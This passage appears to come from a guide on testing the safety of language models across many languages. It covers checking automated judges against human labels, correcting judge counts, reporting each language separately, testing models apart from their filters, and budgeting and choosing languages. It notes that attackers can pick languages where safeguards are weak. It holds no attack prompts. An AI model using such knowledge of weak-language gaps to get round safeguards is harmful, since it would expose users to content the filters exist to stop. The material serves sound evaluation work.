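An incoherent reply with no harmful help gets a "no" to all three questions, but a partly garbled reply with usable instructions gets a "yes" to the second.

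### Step 5: Check the judge model in every language

Researchers often check judge models only in the languages where checking is easiest. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used such judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23, researchers compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language. But one team built a judge for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Fifteen of the papers each used judges from a single model family.

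In one experiment described in the review, several judges assessed equivalent content in 25 languages. Their consistency across languages averaged about 0.3, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In another study, judges tended to prefer English replies even when the user had asked for a different language. A judge with this preference could reward the leakage that a test is meant to find.

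The Japanese counts show why a tester should measure the share of harmful replies that the judge catches. The tester can then correct the judge's total:

estimated harmful share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For the first Japanese model, the judge flagged 10.25% of replies, caught 51% of the unacceptable ones and raised no false alarms. The formula gives an estimate of about 20% unacceptable replies, which matches the human count because the detection rate came from the same replies. With the same detection rate, the estimate for the second model is 5.4%, but the human count was 7.5%. The judge caught a smaller share of the second model's unacceptable replies, so checking the judge on one model doesn't guarantee accuracy on another.

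Annotators should label replies without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name. The agent exercise did part of this by keeping the judges' verdicts out of the main annotation sheet. At least two people should label some of the same replies, so readers know how often humans disagree.

### Step 6: Report every language separately

A model that scores 95% in nine languages and 50% in a tenth averages 90.5%, which hides its failure in the tenth. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results separately for each language, kind of harm and method of attack, and for dialects and scripts where they matter. Each result also needs a margin of error and the percentages of replies that were refusals, harmful answers and confused answers.

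When the same tasks exist in two languages, comparing the results task by task reveals more than comparing two averages. In the agent exercise, the Korean team matched 239 pairs of English and Korean results. Both versions passed in 62 pairs and both failed in 118. Only the English version passed in 50, and only the Korean version passed in 9. If language made no difference and the pairs were independent, a split this uneven among those 59 pairs would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. The split could still reflect stricter annotation in Korean, so the human labels need checking too.

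### Step 7: Test the bare model apart from the product

A commercial chatbot usually combines a model with filters that check requests and replies. Testing only the finished product doesn't show which part failed. Suppose harmful replies get through 5% of the time in two languages. In the first, the model produces them 50% of the time and the filter misses 10% of those. In the second, the model produces them 10% of the time and the filter misses half. The model needs better safety training in the first language, and the filter needs to be better in the second. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the filters separately for this reason.

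Tests of safety filters also need harmless prompts. The Canadian team tried a small safety classifier, Granite Guardian, on the Telugu tasks. It labelled 99% of the fraud prompts and 96.5% of the sensitive-information prompts as harmful, and the team suggests that such a filter could help. But 50 of the 79 sensitive-information tasks came from users with no harmful aim. If the team ran the classifier on the whole set, it must have flagged at least about 47 of those 50. A filter that blocked every prompt would score even higher on this measure, but Telugu speakers couldn't use the model behind it.

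Outside testers can usually separate the model's behavior from the effect of its filters only if the model is open or the developer gives them access to a version without filters. For other products, they can still report results for the whole system, with the date and version tested.

### Cost and the choice of languages

Human labelling is likely to be the largest expense. Testing ten languages with 500 prompts, five runs and two versions (one with filters and one without) produces 50,000 replies. A person spending two minutes on each would need almost 1,700 hours to read them all. If people labelled 400 replies per language and an automated judge labelled the rest, the human work would take about 130 hours, or twice that if two annotators labelled each reply.

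A random sample of 400 replies may contain too few harmful ones to test the judge. If 5% are harmful, the sample will include about 20, and the estimated detection rate could be wrong by more than 20 percentage points. Testers can add replies that two judges rate differently, or that begin with a warning and then continue at length, but they must correct for this selection when they calculate overall rates. Native speakers can also write some harmful replies solely to test the judge.

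Dangerous technical prompts cost more because few people have both the language skills and the technical expertise. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that translators, translation services and annotation platforms can leak sensitive material, and that export laws may restrict who can see it. Part of the test should stay private and change regularly, so that models don't learn the answers in training.

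The world has more than 7,000 languages, so no test can cover them all. The brief suggests full testing for a group of priority languages, basic testing for a second group and a minimum level of safety for the rest. The groups would depend on the number of speakers, the variety of language families and scripts, the available data and where attackers are active. Tests of deliberate attacks should cover more languages than tests of ordinary use, because an attacker can choose any language where the safeguards are weak.

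The languages covered by existing safety tests are a poor guide to which languages most need testing. Mustafa and Wu found that only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 that measure general ability. Central Asian languages, Indigenous languages of the Americas and many African languages are largely absent. Developers of a safety test could work with the communities that have already collected native text for the ability tests.

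To test for leakage, the selection should include pairs of languages that models confuse, such as Cantonese and Mandarin, as well as languages in several scripts. It should also include some languages that the model answers in even though the developer doesn't officially support them. A tester with a small budget could first run a few dozen harmless prompts in many languages, check the language and coherence of the replies, and then pay for full safety tests where the results look worst. The other languages would still need safety tests, because a model can write a language fluently and still be unsafe in it.
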